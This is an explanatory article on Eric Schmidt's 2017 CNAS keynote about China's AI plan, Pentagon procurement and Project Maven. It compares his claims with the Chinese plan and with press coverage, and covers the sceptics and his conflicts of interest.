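# Eric Schmidt's 2017 CNAS keynote on China, the Pentagon and artificial intelligence

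## What was the event, and in what capacity did Schmidt speak?

On 1 November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, answered questions on stage for about 40 minutes at a conference on artificial intelligence (AI) and security in Washington, DC. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, hosted the event. Schmidt also chaired a panel of outside advisers to the US defense secretary, and he complained that the Pentagon was slow to adopt new technology. People mostly remember the appearance for his warning that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and pass it by 2025. Those dates were his paraphrase of a Chinese government plan, and the forecast he gave as his own later in the session was more cautious.

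### The summit

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007. According to CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it is an independent, bipartisan nonprofit that takes no institutional positions, so its fellows' views are their own. People move between CNAS and the government. Robert Work, for example, ran CNAS in 2013 and 2014 and later, as deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven, the military AI project that Schmidt praised on stage. The audience on 1 November already believed that the military should care about AI. It included Work, whom Schmidt pointed out.

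The conference came out of a research initiative that CNAS launched on 25 July 2017 to study how AI would change conflict and the balance of power. Urwitz's *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative* (2017) announced that Paul Scharre, the director of the think tank's technology programme, would lead the work, and that an all-day conference would follow in the fall. The summit's programme, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit* (2017), framed the day as a contest between nations. It argued that earlier industrial revolutions had favoured nations that produced coal and steel, and had turned oil into a strategic resource. AI might shift power in a similar way, and the United States had to prepare in order to "stay ahead of competitors".

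Schmidt spoke second, after an opening keynote by Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Two later speakers, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then worked at OpenAI and later helped found its rival Anthropic. Amodei, a research scientist, spoke on AI safety and cybersecurity. Clark, the director of strategy and communications, spoke in the policy session; according to a biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), his topic was AI and "dual use", meaning technology with both civilian and military applications. The other speakers were mostly academics, including Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who ran a robotics laboratory at Duke University and gave the closing keynote. Reporters from WIRED, The Washington Post and Reuters moderated the panels. The sponsors were Morgan Stanley and three technology companies: Unisys, CSRA and SparkCognition.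 SparkCognition's chief executive, Amir Husain, also sat on a panel.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath who spoke at the event, gave an unflattering account of it in *Don't be evil, don't be brittle* (2018). Of the several AI policy meetings she attended in 2017, it was the only one in the United States. She wrote that China was the only other country anyone "really mentioned", and that people spoke of it more as an abstract competitor than as a government or a people. She also recalled several US generals in the room. Her complaint is slightly too sweeping, since the policy panel included an official of the UN's disarmament research institute and Schmidt himself brought up Iran and Britain, but it fits the organisers' own description of the day's purpose.

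### The interview and its record

CNAS billed Schmidt's appearance as a keynote address, but he gave no prepared speech. Scharre interviewed him, asking eight questions, and then Schmidt took questions from nine audience members. This format affects how to read his remarks about China, which answered different people. He gave the famous dates when Scharre asked how China and the United States compared, and made his own forecast when an audience member asked specifically about the next five years.

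The speech survives as a video and a transcript. The Pentagon's media service posted the video the same day, and DVIDS's *Defense Innovation Advisory Board Chairman Speaks at Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2017) gives its length as 40 minutes and 6 seconds. The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), is dated 13 November. Gregory Allen and Anthony Cho of CNAS prepared it, with a note at the top that it was edited "for clarity". The editing looks light, since the text keeps many false starts and "you know"s, and the editors put their explanatory additions in square brackets. One line can be checked against the Pentagon's same-day news report, Garamone's *America in Danger of Losing Lead in AI, Innovation Board Chair Says* (2017). Both versions have Schmidt doubting that standing watch is a good use of people, and they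 differ by a contraction, a plural and some filler. The video is still the better source for exact wording.

### Two posts and one disclaimer

The programme listed Schmidt as both executive chairman of Alphabet and chair of the Defense Innovation Advisory Board. (The board's own papers call it the Defense Innovation Board.) According to a note at the end of the CNAS transcript, he spoke "in a personal capacity" and not for the Department of Defense.

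The note has no equivalent sentence about Alphabet, and Schmidt did not separate his roles on stage. He used "we" to mean Google when he talked about data centres and the board when he talked about recommendations. He said that he could not suggest Alphabet's products inside the military and never would, but he had a stake in both the company and the board's work. At least one listener, Bryson, later became uneasy about this, and by March 2018 was citing press reports that Google was helping with Project Maven.

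The disclaimer also had little effect on how the Pentagon presented him. Its video named him only as the board's chairman, and Garamone, writing for the department's news service, put the board in the headline and mentioned Google further down. The fair reading is that Schmidt gave his own opinions, not Pentagon policy, and that they drew heavily on what he had seen as the board's chairman.

### The Defense Innovation Board and its recommendations

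Ash Carter, President Obama's last defense secretary, set up the board in 2016 for a renewable two-year term. It is a federal advisory committee, so it debates and votes in public and can only recommend changes. In January 2017 it had 15 members, all volunteers, according to Ferdinando's *Advisory Board Approves 11 DoD Innovation Recommendations* (2017). They included Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and William McRaven, a retired admiral who had led US special operations forces. Members toured military sites, including Bagram Air Force Base in Afghanistan and an aircraft carrier. At a meeting in July 2017, Schmidt described the board's core task as closing the gap between "Silicon Valley thinking" and the way the department made decisions and bought things.

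Schmidt told the CNAS audience that the Defense Innovation Board had made ten recommendations, but by November it had made twelve. Ferdinando, reporting for the Pentagon in January, counted eleven, above a list with twelve entries (the list splits the last recommendation in two). The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017) for 9 January confirm the eleven. Ten passed unanimously, and the first, to appoint a chief innovation officer, passed by nine votes to one. Members also discussed a twelfth, on collecting and sharing data, but didn't vote on it until 12 July, when they adopted it unanimously, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017) for that day. The error is minor, but Schmidt had chaired both meetings, which suggests that he was speaking from memory and that his other numbers and dates should be checked too.

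The fifth recommendation, for a central Pentagon organisation to study AI and machine learning, bears most on the talk. On stage Schmidt called it "the equivalent of an AI institute". Under the Defense Innovation Board's *Recommendations* (2017), the centre would coordinate AI research across the department, keep in touch with universities and private laboratories, and teach the rest of the department what the technology meant for it. Its model was the institutions that the United States had built for nuclear weapons. In the January debate, the geneticist Eric Lander compared doing without deep AI expertise to having done without nuclear expertise from the 1930s onwards.

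In that debate, Schmidt made an argument that he repeated almost unchanged at CNAS. He said the board had seen many soldiers and airmen whose work was to watch things, and that computers watch better and do not tire. A military scientist had told him that human watchers make errors, but in January he could not recall the rate, according to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes. In November he said it was a third, in various tests. He named no study on either occasion.

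Carter had accepted the idea of an AI centre in October 2016, before the board's final vote. In early 2017, as the administration changed, Federal News Network reported that the Pentagon was planning the centre, but that nobody could be sure President Trump and his nominee for defense secretary, James Mattis, would share Carter's interest. In November, Schmidt still described the centre as something the board recommended.

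The board had also discussed problems with procurement, the process by which the military specifies, contracts for and receives its equipment, before Schmidt complained about them. The sixth recommendation was that officials make more use of waivers the law already allowed. Sunstein argued that the rules were less rigid than the culture around them. The tenth was a rapid move to cloud computing. In July Milo Medin, a Google executive on the board, estimated that acquiring a software system took four to five years. He described a Navy ship that still measured depth with vacuum tubes from the 1950s or 1960s, alongside a computer that the Navy had only just upgraded from Windows 98 to Windows XP. When Schmidt asked him whether the software problem was really solvable, Medin said he thought it was, provided that the buyers understood software.

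### Autumn 2017

The Pentagon had been talking about AI for some years. Cohen, in *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* (2017), traces the idea that AI would define the next generation of warfare, the "Third Offset Strategy", to Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel in 2014. The Pentagon had done much less in practice, and Project Maven was its attempt to change that. Work founded the project on 26 April 2017 with a memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), and called the department's efforts so far "tentative steps" in it.

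Maven was meant to sort video from drones. The department could not keep up with its footage. A team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of what a single drone recorded, according to Allen (2017), who also worked on the transcript. Analysts spent much of their time counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Maven's staff set out to have neural networks do the counting. First, people labelled more than 150,000 images by hand. The developers then trained the networks on these images, gave early versions to working analysts and made corrections when the analysts objected. According to a Department of Defense report from July, the immediate target was 38 classes of objects, mainly ones that mattered in the fight against the Islamic State. The project began with six people and cost about $70 million.

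The Pentagon chose this task deliberately, after outside experts advised it to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional mistake would do little harm. Maven had not yet put anything into use when Schmidt spoke. A week earlier, on 24 October, its director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, was still looking for partners among more than 300 people from companies and universities, according to Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*. The first algorithms reached analysts in early December. That month, Allen called the result a "frankly incredible success", citing the speed and praise from users, but he gave no error rates.

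People in the room saw less under way in Washington outside the Pentagon. Schmidt said the country had no national AI strategy. An audience member complained that President Trump's latest budget proposal cut money for science and technology, and Schmidt agreed that it reduced funding for basic research. Three weeks later, in the CNAS commentary *It's time for congressional hearings on weaponized AI* (2017), Allen was still asking Congress to take up the subject.

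China's State Council, by contrast, had issued a plan in July 2017, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Schmidt told the audience that it had come out "a month ago", but it was more than three months old.

### The match in Wuzhen

Schmidt had also seen something of Chinese AI firsthand, on a trip to watch a match of Go, an ancient Chinese strategy game. DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, had built a Go-playing program called AlphaGo, which beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The following year DeepMind took it to Wuzhen, a town near Shanghai, to play Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player. AlphaGo won every game, and DeepMind retired it from competition, as Hassabis and Silver explained in *AlphaGo's next move* (2017).

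Schmidt dated the trip to April, but the event took place from 23 to 27 May. DeepMind (2017) announced it on 10 April, which may be where he got the month. DeepMind staged the event with partners including the Chinese government, and the week included a forum where Schmidt and other Google executives appeared alongside Chinese academics and company founders. He told the CNAS audience that the turnout of China's top computer scientists interested him more than the games did, and that he had concluded China would use AI for both commercial and military ends.

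Schmidt also described the program itself incorrectly. He said that it had learned Go "in seven days from zero" and gone on to beat the best human player, but he conflated two programs. The version that beat Ke Jie was called Master, and Silver and Hassabis write in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) that every version before Zero had begun by training on thousands of games between human players. AlphaGo Zero started from nothing and learned only by playing against itself. It took three days to overtake the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and 40 days to overtake Master. DeepMind announced it on 18 October, nearly five months after the match in Wuzhen and two weeks before Schmidt spoke.

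## What did Schmidt say about China, the Pentagon and the risks of AI?

As with AlphaGo, Schmidt got the outline of the Chinese plan right but changed an important detail. When Scharre brought up China, Schmidt said he had read the strategy it had announced, called it "pretty simple", and gave three dates.

### The Chinese plan and Schmidt's paraphrase

The table shows Schmidt's words, from the CNAS transcript, next to the plan's goals, from the English translation by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), *Full Translation*.

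| Year | Goal in the Chinese plan | Schmidt's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | China's overall AI technology and applications are "in step with globally advanced levels" | "they will have caught up" |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; "some technologies and applications" reach a world-leading level | "they will be better than us" |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications reach world-leading levels; China is "the world's primary AI innovation center" | "they will dominate the industries of AI" |

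The 2020 entries match well enough, but the 2025 entries don't. A country can lead the world in some technologies and still be behind overall. The plan described China as already being in that position in 2017, leading the world in voice and visual recognition, with overall leadership as a goal for 2030.

The word "some" comes from the Chinese original, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (China's State Council, 2017), which has 部分 ("some" or "part") in the goal for 2025 and 总体 ("overall") in the goal for 2030. A second English version, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (China's State Council, 2017), has "parts of the technology and application" for 2025. Its wording for 2030 is also milder, with China as "the major" innovation centre rather than the "primary" one.

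Like Schmidt, Caixin Global brought the date forward in the headline of its July article, *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017), but the article itself gave 2030 as the year China would become a major centre for AI. By contrast, MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) described the 2025 goal as some world-leading breakthroughs, with clear leadership only in 2030.

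The plan also describes China's position less confidently than Schmidt suggested. It never names the United States, but it describes a gap between China and "developed countries", listing a lack of major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and software, and a shortage of top researchers. Its economic targets were still steep. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Caixin Global cited an estimate of 15.2 billion for 2017, so the first target meant growing about tenfold in three years.

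The translators disagreed a little about how much the plan reveals about the future in a commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa, with little about how to achieve its goals beyond spending money. He thought it a mistake to see it mainly as a bid for world domination, since much of it concerned domestic problems such as the cost of health care in an ageing country. But he also expected the government to put considerable resources into it. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster doubted that one nation could lead in "AI" as a whole, because many applications depend on local languages and data. Elsa Kania was closer to Schmidt and thought China might surpass the United States.

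MacroPolo also called the plan a "wish list", but explained that it could still have an effect because local officials want promotion and the plan gave them hundreds of specific projects to subsidise or buy. On this account, the plan is good evidence of what Beijing wanted and where money would go, but weak evidence of when its goals would be met. Schmidt fairly used it as evidence of intent when he said "they have announced their strategy", but his case was weaker on the dates.

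### Schmidt's own forecast

Schmidt gave his own forecast later, when an audience member asked how likely the United States was to still be dominant in five years. The man thought that China could outspend the United States by orders of magnitude and that American immigration policy was driving students away.

Schmidt assumed that the American lead in AI would continue over the next five years but that China would catch up "extremely quickly", so that by the end of that period the two would "kind of be at the same level, possibly". He found it hard to see how China could pass the United States by then, although he called its rate of improvement impressive.

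Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) quotes Schmidt as saying "and *then* that China will catch up", which could mean that China starts catching up only after five years. The CNAS transcript has no "then", and in the next sentence Schmidt says China could reach parity at the five-year mark, in late 2022. He gave no year in either version for China to pass the United States.

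The 2025 date came from the State Council, but the claim that China would be "better than us" by then was Schmidt's interpretation of a weaker goal. At least one news report from the time, Military Times' *China on path to eclipse US with AI, warns Google head* (2017), presented the three dates as Schmidt "describing the plan" and gave his own prediction of parity separately. He predicted parity about two years later than the plan did, and his forecast did not extend to 2025.

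That doesn't entirely clear him, because he presented the dates as a reason for alarm and raised no doubts about them. When Geoff Odlum of the State Department later told Schmidt that he had said China would be ahead by 2020, Schmidt did not correct him, though this misstated even the paraphrase. Schmidt's forecast is also compatible with China passing the United States in 2023 or 2024. In a later interview with CBS News, when he chaired a national commission on AI, he said America was still ahead but expected China to catch up in "a few years, not five years".

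Schmidt also took China seriously because of its talent in computing. He mentioned the computer scientists who had turned out for the AlphaGo match, and programming contests in which Chinese competitors won many of the top places. He said anyone who doubted that China's education system could produce AI talent was wrong. The contests are weak evidence for this because they reward solving set problems, and the plan's drafters put a lack of original research first among China's weaknesses.

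His claim that China had publicly declared both commercial and military aims was better supported. The plan has a section on sharing AI between civilian and military organisations, and it lists command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment as uses.

### What he wanted the United States to do

Schmidt's first remedy was a national strategy. He compared the moment to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957 that led to the creation of NASA, and to President Eisenhower's interstate highways. (Congress had approved the highway programme the year before Sputnik.) The highways had a military justification, but he thought the whole country had benefited from them whether or not they were needed to move missiles. He expected AI research to bring similarly wide benefits, and he did not mind whether the government paid for it out of fear or ambition.

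Schmidt said the United States should be "more like us" and fund basic research rather than copy Chinese policies. He said President Trump's budget was going in "the wrong direction". According to Defense One, the budget proposed cutting basic science and research by $4.3 billion, or about 13 percent, from 2016 levels, while increasing funding for such work at the Pentagon by $117 million. Schmidt also wanted the military to pay for open, unclassified research at universities and to have its own AI researchers. It could then call someone it trusted and ask how Chinese research compared with American research.

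His third remedy was immigration. He said some of the best people in AI came from countries whose citizens the United States would not admit, such as Iran. "I want them here!" he said, adding that he wanted them working for Alphabet and Google. Trump's September 2017 travel order covered Iran, although courts had so far stopped the administration from enforcing it, according to Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (2017). Schmidt was openly arguing for his company's interest as well as the country's, but the argument doesn't depend on his motive. If a researcher is going to build AI somewhere, a government worried about falling behind has a reason to want it built at home.

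Despite these complaints, Schmidt saw encouraging signs. Private companies were funding a great deal of AI work, and computer science had overtaken economics as the most popular subject at Princeton. Friends who were professors told him the new students were exceptionally good. He said he was "very optimistic" about that generation and worried mainly that the country was framing the problem badly.

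### Why the Pentagon was slow

Schmidt's argument about procurement has four steps:

1. The military generally doesn't build things. It hires contractors.
2. Contractors build what the military asks for.
3. The military has not been asking for AI.
4. Getting from a specification to a delivered system takes "5-10-20-30 years".

If that is right, a specification that leaves out AI today can keep it out of the equipment for decades. Schmidt's solution was to write AI and machine learning into every procurement. But he said the contractors were mostly good at hardware and "not very good at software", so requiring AI would not guarantee good AI. He thought the Pentagon had the money to fix this. Military salaries were far too low for people getting multimillion-dollar offers in their twenties, but software contractors could pay the market rate.

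The range of 5 to 30 years is imprecise. Schmidt named no programmes, and he joked that he could make it worse. Medin's July estimate of four to five years for a software system is just below the low end of that range. In April 2018, Schmidt told the House Armed Services Committee that software is usually outdated within two years (*Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, 2018). A system that takes five years to deliver could therefore be obsolete when it arrives, unless someone keeps updating it during development.

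In his testimony, Schmidt also explained why the military had not been asking for AI, which he never did on stage. He blamed the "requirements process", in which the Pentagon works out in detail what it needs before anyone builds it. He thought this had made sense for nuclear weapons, stealth aircraft and precision weapons, when the Pentagon led the technology and could wait for a perfect answer. Now that private companies led, he called the process the "single greatest barrier" to rapid technological progress. He also disagreed with people who called the Pentagon averse to risk. He thought it took enormous risks but moved them from headquarters to the battlefield, where soldiers waited years for current technology.

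Schmidt told Scharre that the Pentagon's leaders understood this under both Carter and Mattis, but that everyone can understand something and yet "they cannot collectively act". He expected the rules to change in a major war, but thought planning took too long in peacetime. The Pentagon had just announced a large cloud computing project, which people told him was moving very quickly by its standards. He thought it was still too slow, and admitted that he said the same at Google.

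He was not quite consistent about the cause. On stage he called it a matter of "strategy and will", while in the testimony he blamed inertia and said that will was not the problem. The testimony fits his own evidence better, since he had just described leaders who passionately wanted AI. He also explained there that willing people could get stuck because so many offices shared responsibility that senior leaders did not feel they owned a decision, and because staff had little to gain from a success and a lot to lose from a failure.

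### Standing watch, retyping and Project Maven

Schmidt's main example of what AI could do for the military was standing watch, an example he had also used in January. A computer would watch and raise an alert when something changed. This time he went further and called computer vision "a solved problem compared to human vision".

That was too strong. He cited an error rate of one-third for people but gave none for computers. A few minutes earlier, he had called the technology "essentially magic" and said that scientists could not explain some of its failures. He had also said that terrorism is hard for AI because it is rare and the algorithms need many examples to learn from. Attacks on a guarded base are also rare, so his proposal avoids this difficulty only if the computer flags any change and a person decides what it means, which is a more modest and more plausible use than replacing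 the people on watch.

His other example was "turn and type", in which soldiers sat between two screens, reading data from one system and typing it into another because the systems could not exchange data. This is a good example of waste, but fixing it requires compatible software rather than AI. Schmidt partly acknowledged this when he said that many of the gains lay in straightforward problems that were "right in front of you".

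He praised Project Maven because a mistake in sorting drone video would not directly endanger anyone, and because its developers trained it on open-source data, which is always more plentiful than secret data. In his 2018 testimony he called Maven the department's most successful attempt so far to deliver AI. He also cited Kessel Run, an Air Force project in which more than 70 airmen had learned modern software development and were releasing new features every week. Both projects had developed largely outside the normal procurement process, which supports his diagnosis but also shows that parts of the Pentagon could already bypass that process.

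### Hacking, arms races and superintelligence

In the first question from the audience, Joanna Bryson asked whether using one computer vision system to keep watch would create a single point of failure that somebody could hack or manipulate. She pointed out that thousands of soldiers would presumably raise the alarm if something strange was going on.

Schmidt agreed that a hacked tool is worse than no tool. He said a human should be "in the loop" for anything involving the use of force, and the military should start with systems that make soldiers more efficient. If a computer reports a missile launch, someone can check another site before acting. His answer to hacking was to "make one that's not hackable". He called these straightforward engineering problems, like building ships that don't sink.

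The cross-check is a good answer as long as the second site does not fail in the same way as the first. The part about hacking is much weaker, and Schmidt undermined it later in the session. He told Odlum that government computers still ran Windows 95, that the Chinese had thoroughly penetrated it, and that anyone who thought their network was secure was mistaken.

Another questioner, who had worked at Google, said its machine learning systems could go wrong even without an attacker when the world changed suddenly, as when searches for candy surged at Halloween. He said about half of Google's machine learning teams were writing software to monitor and test the rest, and he thought universities and the Defense Department were well behind. These techniques were a more practical answer to Bryson's worry than Schmidt's had been, and Schmidt agreed that companies should share some of them.

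Odlum asked whether technology companies would work with the government on limits to what they developed or exported. Schmidt asked why anyone would want limits. Odlum said they would be meant to prevent an AI arms race or the spread of AI weapons. Schmidt admitted that China's progress concerned him but would not call it an arms race, which "depends on how its done". He said he was provoking Odlum because people jump so easily to films about robots. Odlum replied that he was not talking about *The Terminator* and that AI might soon reach the stage nuclear weapons had reached in the 1940s.

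Schmidt hoped not. He said cyberattacks differ from nuclear weapons because a country can defend itself against them, so the government should start by fixing its computers. He worried about "premature regulation" and didn't yet know what anyone would regulate. He also said that if companies had to hand each new algorithm to the government, the algorithms would leak. These are reasonable objections to one rule, but they don't answer Odlum's question about weapons, which a government could restrict without collecting anybody's algorithms. Schmidt was also selective about the nuclear comparison, since he had used the nuclear laboratories as a model for a Pentagon AI institute but resisted the comparison when it supported arms control.

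Scharre then asked whether the United States should restrict exports of any components. Schmidt called it a reasonable debate but doubted that controls would work very well. He said the industry moved quickly, the mathematics was widely understood, and AI had no equivalent of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed to make a nuclear bomb. He added that if anyone invented general intelligence, it would be DeepMind, which was in London.

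Schmidt was right about the mathematics, but AI also needs chips, and the plan he had read listed high-end chips among the things China lacked. Triolo and Webster had pointed to the same weakness in August, naming the graphics processors used for machine learning. Chips are less scarce than plutonium, but they are physical goods, so a government can try to stop them at a border.

Schmidt also said that technology companies were wary of military work because they feared the military would use their products "to kill people incorrectly", a concern he traced to the Vietnam War. He expected new companies whose values were closer to the military's to do most of this work.

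A man asked about superintelligence, citing Elon Musk's warnings that AI would be a disaster for humanity. He imagined countries fighting each other with superintelligent systems and asked when DeepMind would set two of its own systems against each other. Schmidt said this belonged in "the movie department". He said that present systems were very good at imprecise pattern matching, and that AlphaGo had succeeded at a game with absolutely clear rules. Some people thought superintelligence would come eventually, he said, but it would certainly not come "in the next few years".

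He then said that Musk was not right "at all", and that AI would make people smarter and more productive, lengthen their lives and reduce conflict. He called this his personal view and said that most of his colleagues shared it. His remarks about pattern matching support the claim about timing, but they do little to show that Musk was wrong about the danger, since a superintelligence that is decades away could still be a disaster.

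## How did the defence press report the talk, and who responded?

Odlum, the State Department official in the audience, was the first to treat the Chinese plan's dates as Schmidt's own prediction, and Schmidt did not correct him. Two outlets made a similar mistake, which is partly understandable if their reporters heard that exchange.

### The news coverage

Defense One and Breaking Defense covered the talk the day Schmidt gave it, as did Garamone for the Pentagon's news service. Military.com's *Google Exec* (2017) and the Washington Examiner's *Google* (2017) also reported it. Aaron Mehta returned to it in January 2018, in a C4ISRNET article about the Trump administration's plans for AI.

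| Report | What it led with | How it handled 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense One | China passing the United States, with the Trump administration's help | Schmidt's prediction in the headline, part of the plan in the text |
| Military.com | China passing the United States unless America changes its mindset | Schmidt's prediction in the headline and first sentence |
| Breaking Defense | Robert Work's reaction to Schmidt's call for a national strategy | No mention |
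| Washington Examiner | China's military planning to "dominate" AI | No mention |
| Garamone | The Pentagon's need to invest in AI | No mention in the opening paragraphs |
| C4ISRNET | AI's place in the new National Security Strategy | Part of the plan |

Defense One's text was more accurate than its headline. The reporter, Patrick Tucker, gave the three dates as the plan's timeline and quoted Schmidt's remark about the next five years separately. The extra "then" in his version of that remark may explain the headline. If the American lead lasts until late 2022 and China then catches up very quickly, 2025 is a natural guess for when China goes ahead. CNAS reposted the headline on its own website, which also carries the transcript that shows the misattribution.

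Military.com was less careful. It opened by reporting that Schmidt said China would pass the United States "in just seven years" if America didn't change its mindset, a condition he had not attached to the dates. A few lines later it quoted him saying that the Chinese government "said that", so an attentive reader could work out that the dates were the Chinese government's.

Breaking Defense did not mention 2025, but it made Schmidt's own forecast more alarming. It reported that he expected China to catch up with the United States in about five years and then pass it "extremely quickly", words he had used only about catching up.

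The Washington Examiner wrongly attributed the plan to the Chinese military. The State Council had issued it, and Schmidt had credited "the government". Much of the article was about slow procurement, but it also noted that Mattis had told reporters in August that the Pentagon had to get better at integrating AI, since he saw many of the greatest advances in private industry on the West Coast. His remarks support Schmidt's claim that the department's leaders understood the problem.

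Garamone, writing for the Pentagon's own news service, also concentrated on the Pentagon. He reported that catching up in AI was the most important of the Defense Innovation Board's recommendations, although Schmidt had called it "one of the most important" points.

Like Military Times in November, Mehta distinguished the plan's dates from Schmidt's forecast. But he dated the plan to 2016 and wrote that Schmidt thought Beijing was on track to meet it, although under Schmidt's forecast China would miss its first goal by about two years.

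### Robert Work and Gregory Allen

Work told Breaking Defense that Schmidt was "absolutely right" to call for a national plan. The talk reminded him of Nikita Khrushchev banging his shoe at the UN and saying "We will bury you", though Khrushchev made that threat in Moscow in 1956, four years before the shoe incident. Work thought the response had to come from the highest levels of the federal government because the Pentagon could not fix the problem alone.

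He proposed that the government give promising AI students a free education. In return, they would serve in an AI reserve corps, something between the military Reserves and the National Guard. They could earn high salaries at Alphabet or Facebook while still lending their skills to the country. This would get around the low military salaries that Schmidt had complained about, but it would do little about slow procurement.

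The reporters asked Work whether the country would make such an effort without a shock like Sputnik. "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind," he replied. Breaking Defense still declared in a headline that the Sputnik moment was now. By the end of the month, Work had also told CNN that the United States faced another Sputnik moment, as Cohen reported.

In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), Allen went further than Schmidt's forecast, writing that China was likely to dominate AI and its military applications without a massive shift in US policy. CNAS posted the article on 4 December, three weeks after the transcript that Allen had helped to prepare. Like Schmidt, he overstated the goal of China's plan, describing it as announcing that the country would lead the world in AI by 2025.

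Allen's main evidence was that Chinese programmers routinely won international machine learning competitions, and that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had built a speech recognition system that outperformed humans a year before any Western firm did. He also pointed to joint military and commercial laboratories, where engineers might test a luxury self-driving car one week and a self-driving tank the next. He thought China's advantage lay in its strategic focus and funding. Beijing had not announced a total for AI spending, but he expected billions, and noted that its 2014 semiconductor plan had eventually received $150 billion over ten years. Meanwhile, the Trump administration wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's AI budget by 10 percent.

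This is good evidence that China was a serious competitor, which Allen said some people in the military and Silicon Valley still denied. It is weaker evidence of dominance, because Allen himself wrote that China remained behind overall, and a large budget does not guarantee results.

### The sceptics

None of the articles in Defense One, Breaking Defense, Military.com, the Washington Examiner or C4ISRNET quoted anyone who thought Schmidt was overrating China. The published dissent came from researchers. Creemers and MacroPolo had already compared the plan to a wish list, and in March 2018 a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute tried to measure China's progress in AI.

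Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, listed "China is winning the AI arms race" among four myths about Chinese AI. He divided AI development into four drivers: chips, data, research and algorithms, and commercial companies. For each driver, he found measures with reliable figures for both China and the United States and calculated each country's share of the world total. He then combined these shares into an index from 0 to 100, on which the United States scored 33 and China 17.

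China was ahead only in data. Ding calculated that he would have to weight data more than four times as heavily as each of the other drivers for the two countries to score equally. He called the index a first cut and warned readers not to rely much on the exact numbers.

The index measures where the two countries stood but not how fast China was improving, so it doesn't rule out Schmidt's forecast of parity by late 2022. It fits badly with the prediction that "by 2020 they will have caught up", because China would have had to double its score relative to America's in under three years.

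Ding also disagreed with Allen about China's strategic focus. He found that ministries, local governments, companies and laboratories were pursuing their own interests. An earlier AI plan had put four agencies in charge, but the State Council's plan made an office under one of them, the science ministry, responsible for implementation. The industry ministry, one of the agencies left out, published its own three-year plan that December.

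The Chinese state had made a similar push into biotechnology, which it named a priority in the 1980s and allocated about 1.5 billion yuan between 1986 and 2000. Yet China accounted for 2.5 percent of new molecules between 2007 and 2015, compared with 56.3 percent for the United States. Ding thought the comparison was limited because much richer private companies were backing AI. Alibaba alone had announced $15 billion for AI-related research.

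He thought the plan showed a clear ambition to lead the world, and he agreed with Allen about AlphaGo, whose 2016 victory two professors consulted on the plan had called a "Sputnik moment" for China. But he told Axios, in *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018), that "some of the rhetoric about China's AI advances has been overblown". Like Schmidt, he said in that interview that the United States should make sure talented researchers wanted to come and stay. He and Schmidt disagreed more about how strong China already was than about what the United States should do.

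*The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), raised a different doubt, suggesting that the inflated valuations of China's AI start-ups could be a sign of a bubble. If so, the sums flowing into Chinese AI, which had impressed Allen, were a poor guide to its strength. But the paper also identified areas where the United States risked falling behind.

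### Schmidt's financial interests

The defence press mostly treated Schmidt's two posts as credentials. According to the CNAS transcript, Schmidt himself raised the possibility of a conflict of interest in his last answer. He promised not to promote Alphabet's products inside the military, and said he was not very worried because the military bought things so differently from the way technology companies worked. But his promise covered only part of the problem, because the board he chaired had recommended that the Pentagon move to cloud computing, which Google sold, so he could help the company without naming it.

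According to *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019), a Pentagon official named Roma Laster had already been worried about this. Laster, a former Marine, was responsible for making sure that the board's members followed ethics rules. At one briefing, Schmidt asked which company provided the cloud service for a data project. When told it was Amazon, he asked whether the team had considered other providers. Laster recorded this in a memo as a "point of concern".

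She also asked for clarification of a directive from Mattis that let board members travel and talk to people throughout the department. Three members had ties to Google, and she feared this access would give companies an unfair advantage. According to a grievance she later filed, Schmidt threatened to go over her head to Mattis, and she was told never to speak to Schmidt again. The department removed her from the board in November 2017, the month of the CNAS talk, and rejected the grievance.

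Schmidt declined to be interviewed for the article. The department denied that Mattis had extended Schmidt's privileges, and Mattis's former press secretary said that all members needed full access to do their jobs. One supporter of Silicon Valley called the dispute a textbook case of bureaucrats using rules to slow change, a complaint close to Schmidt's own about the Pentagon. Much of the story relies on unnamed officials and Laster's account, and the reporters cited no finding that Schmidt had broken the law.

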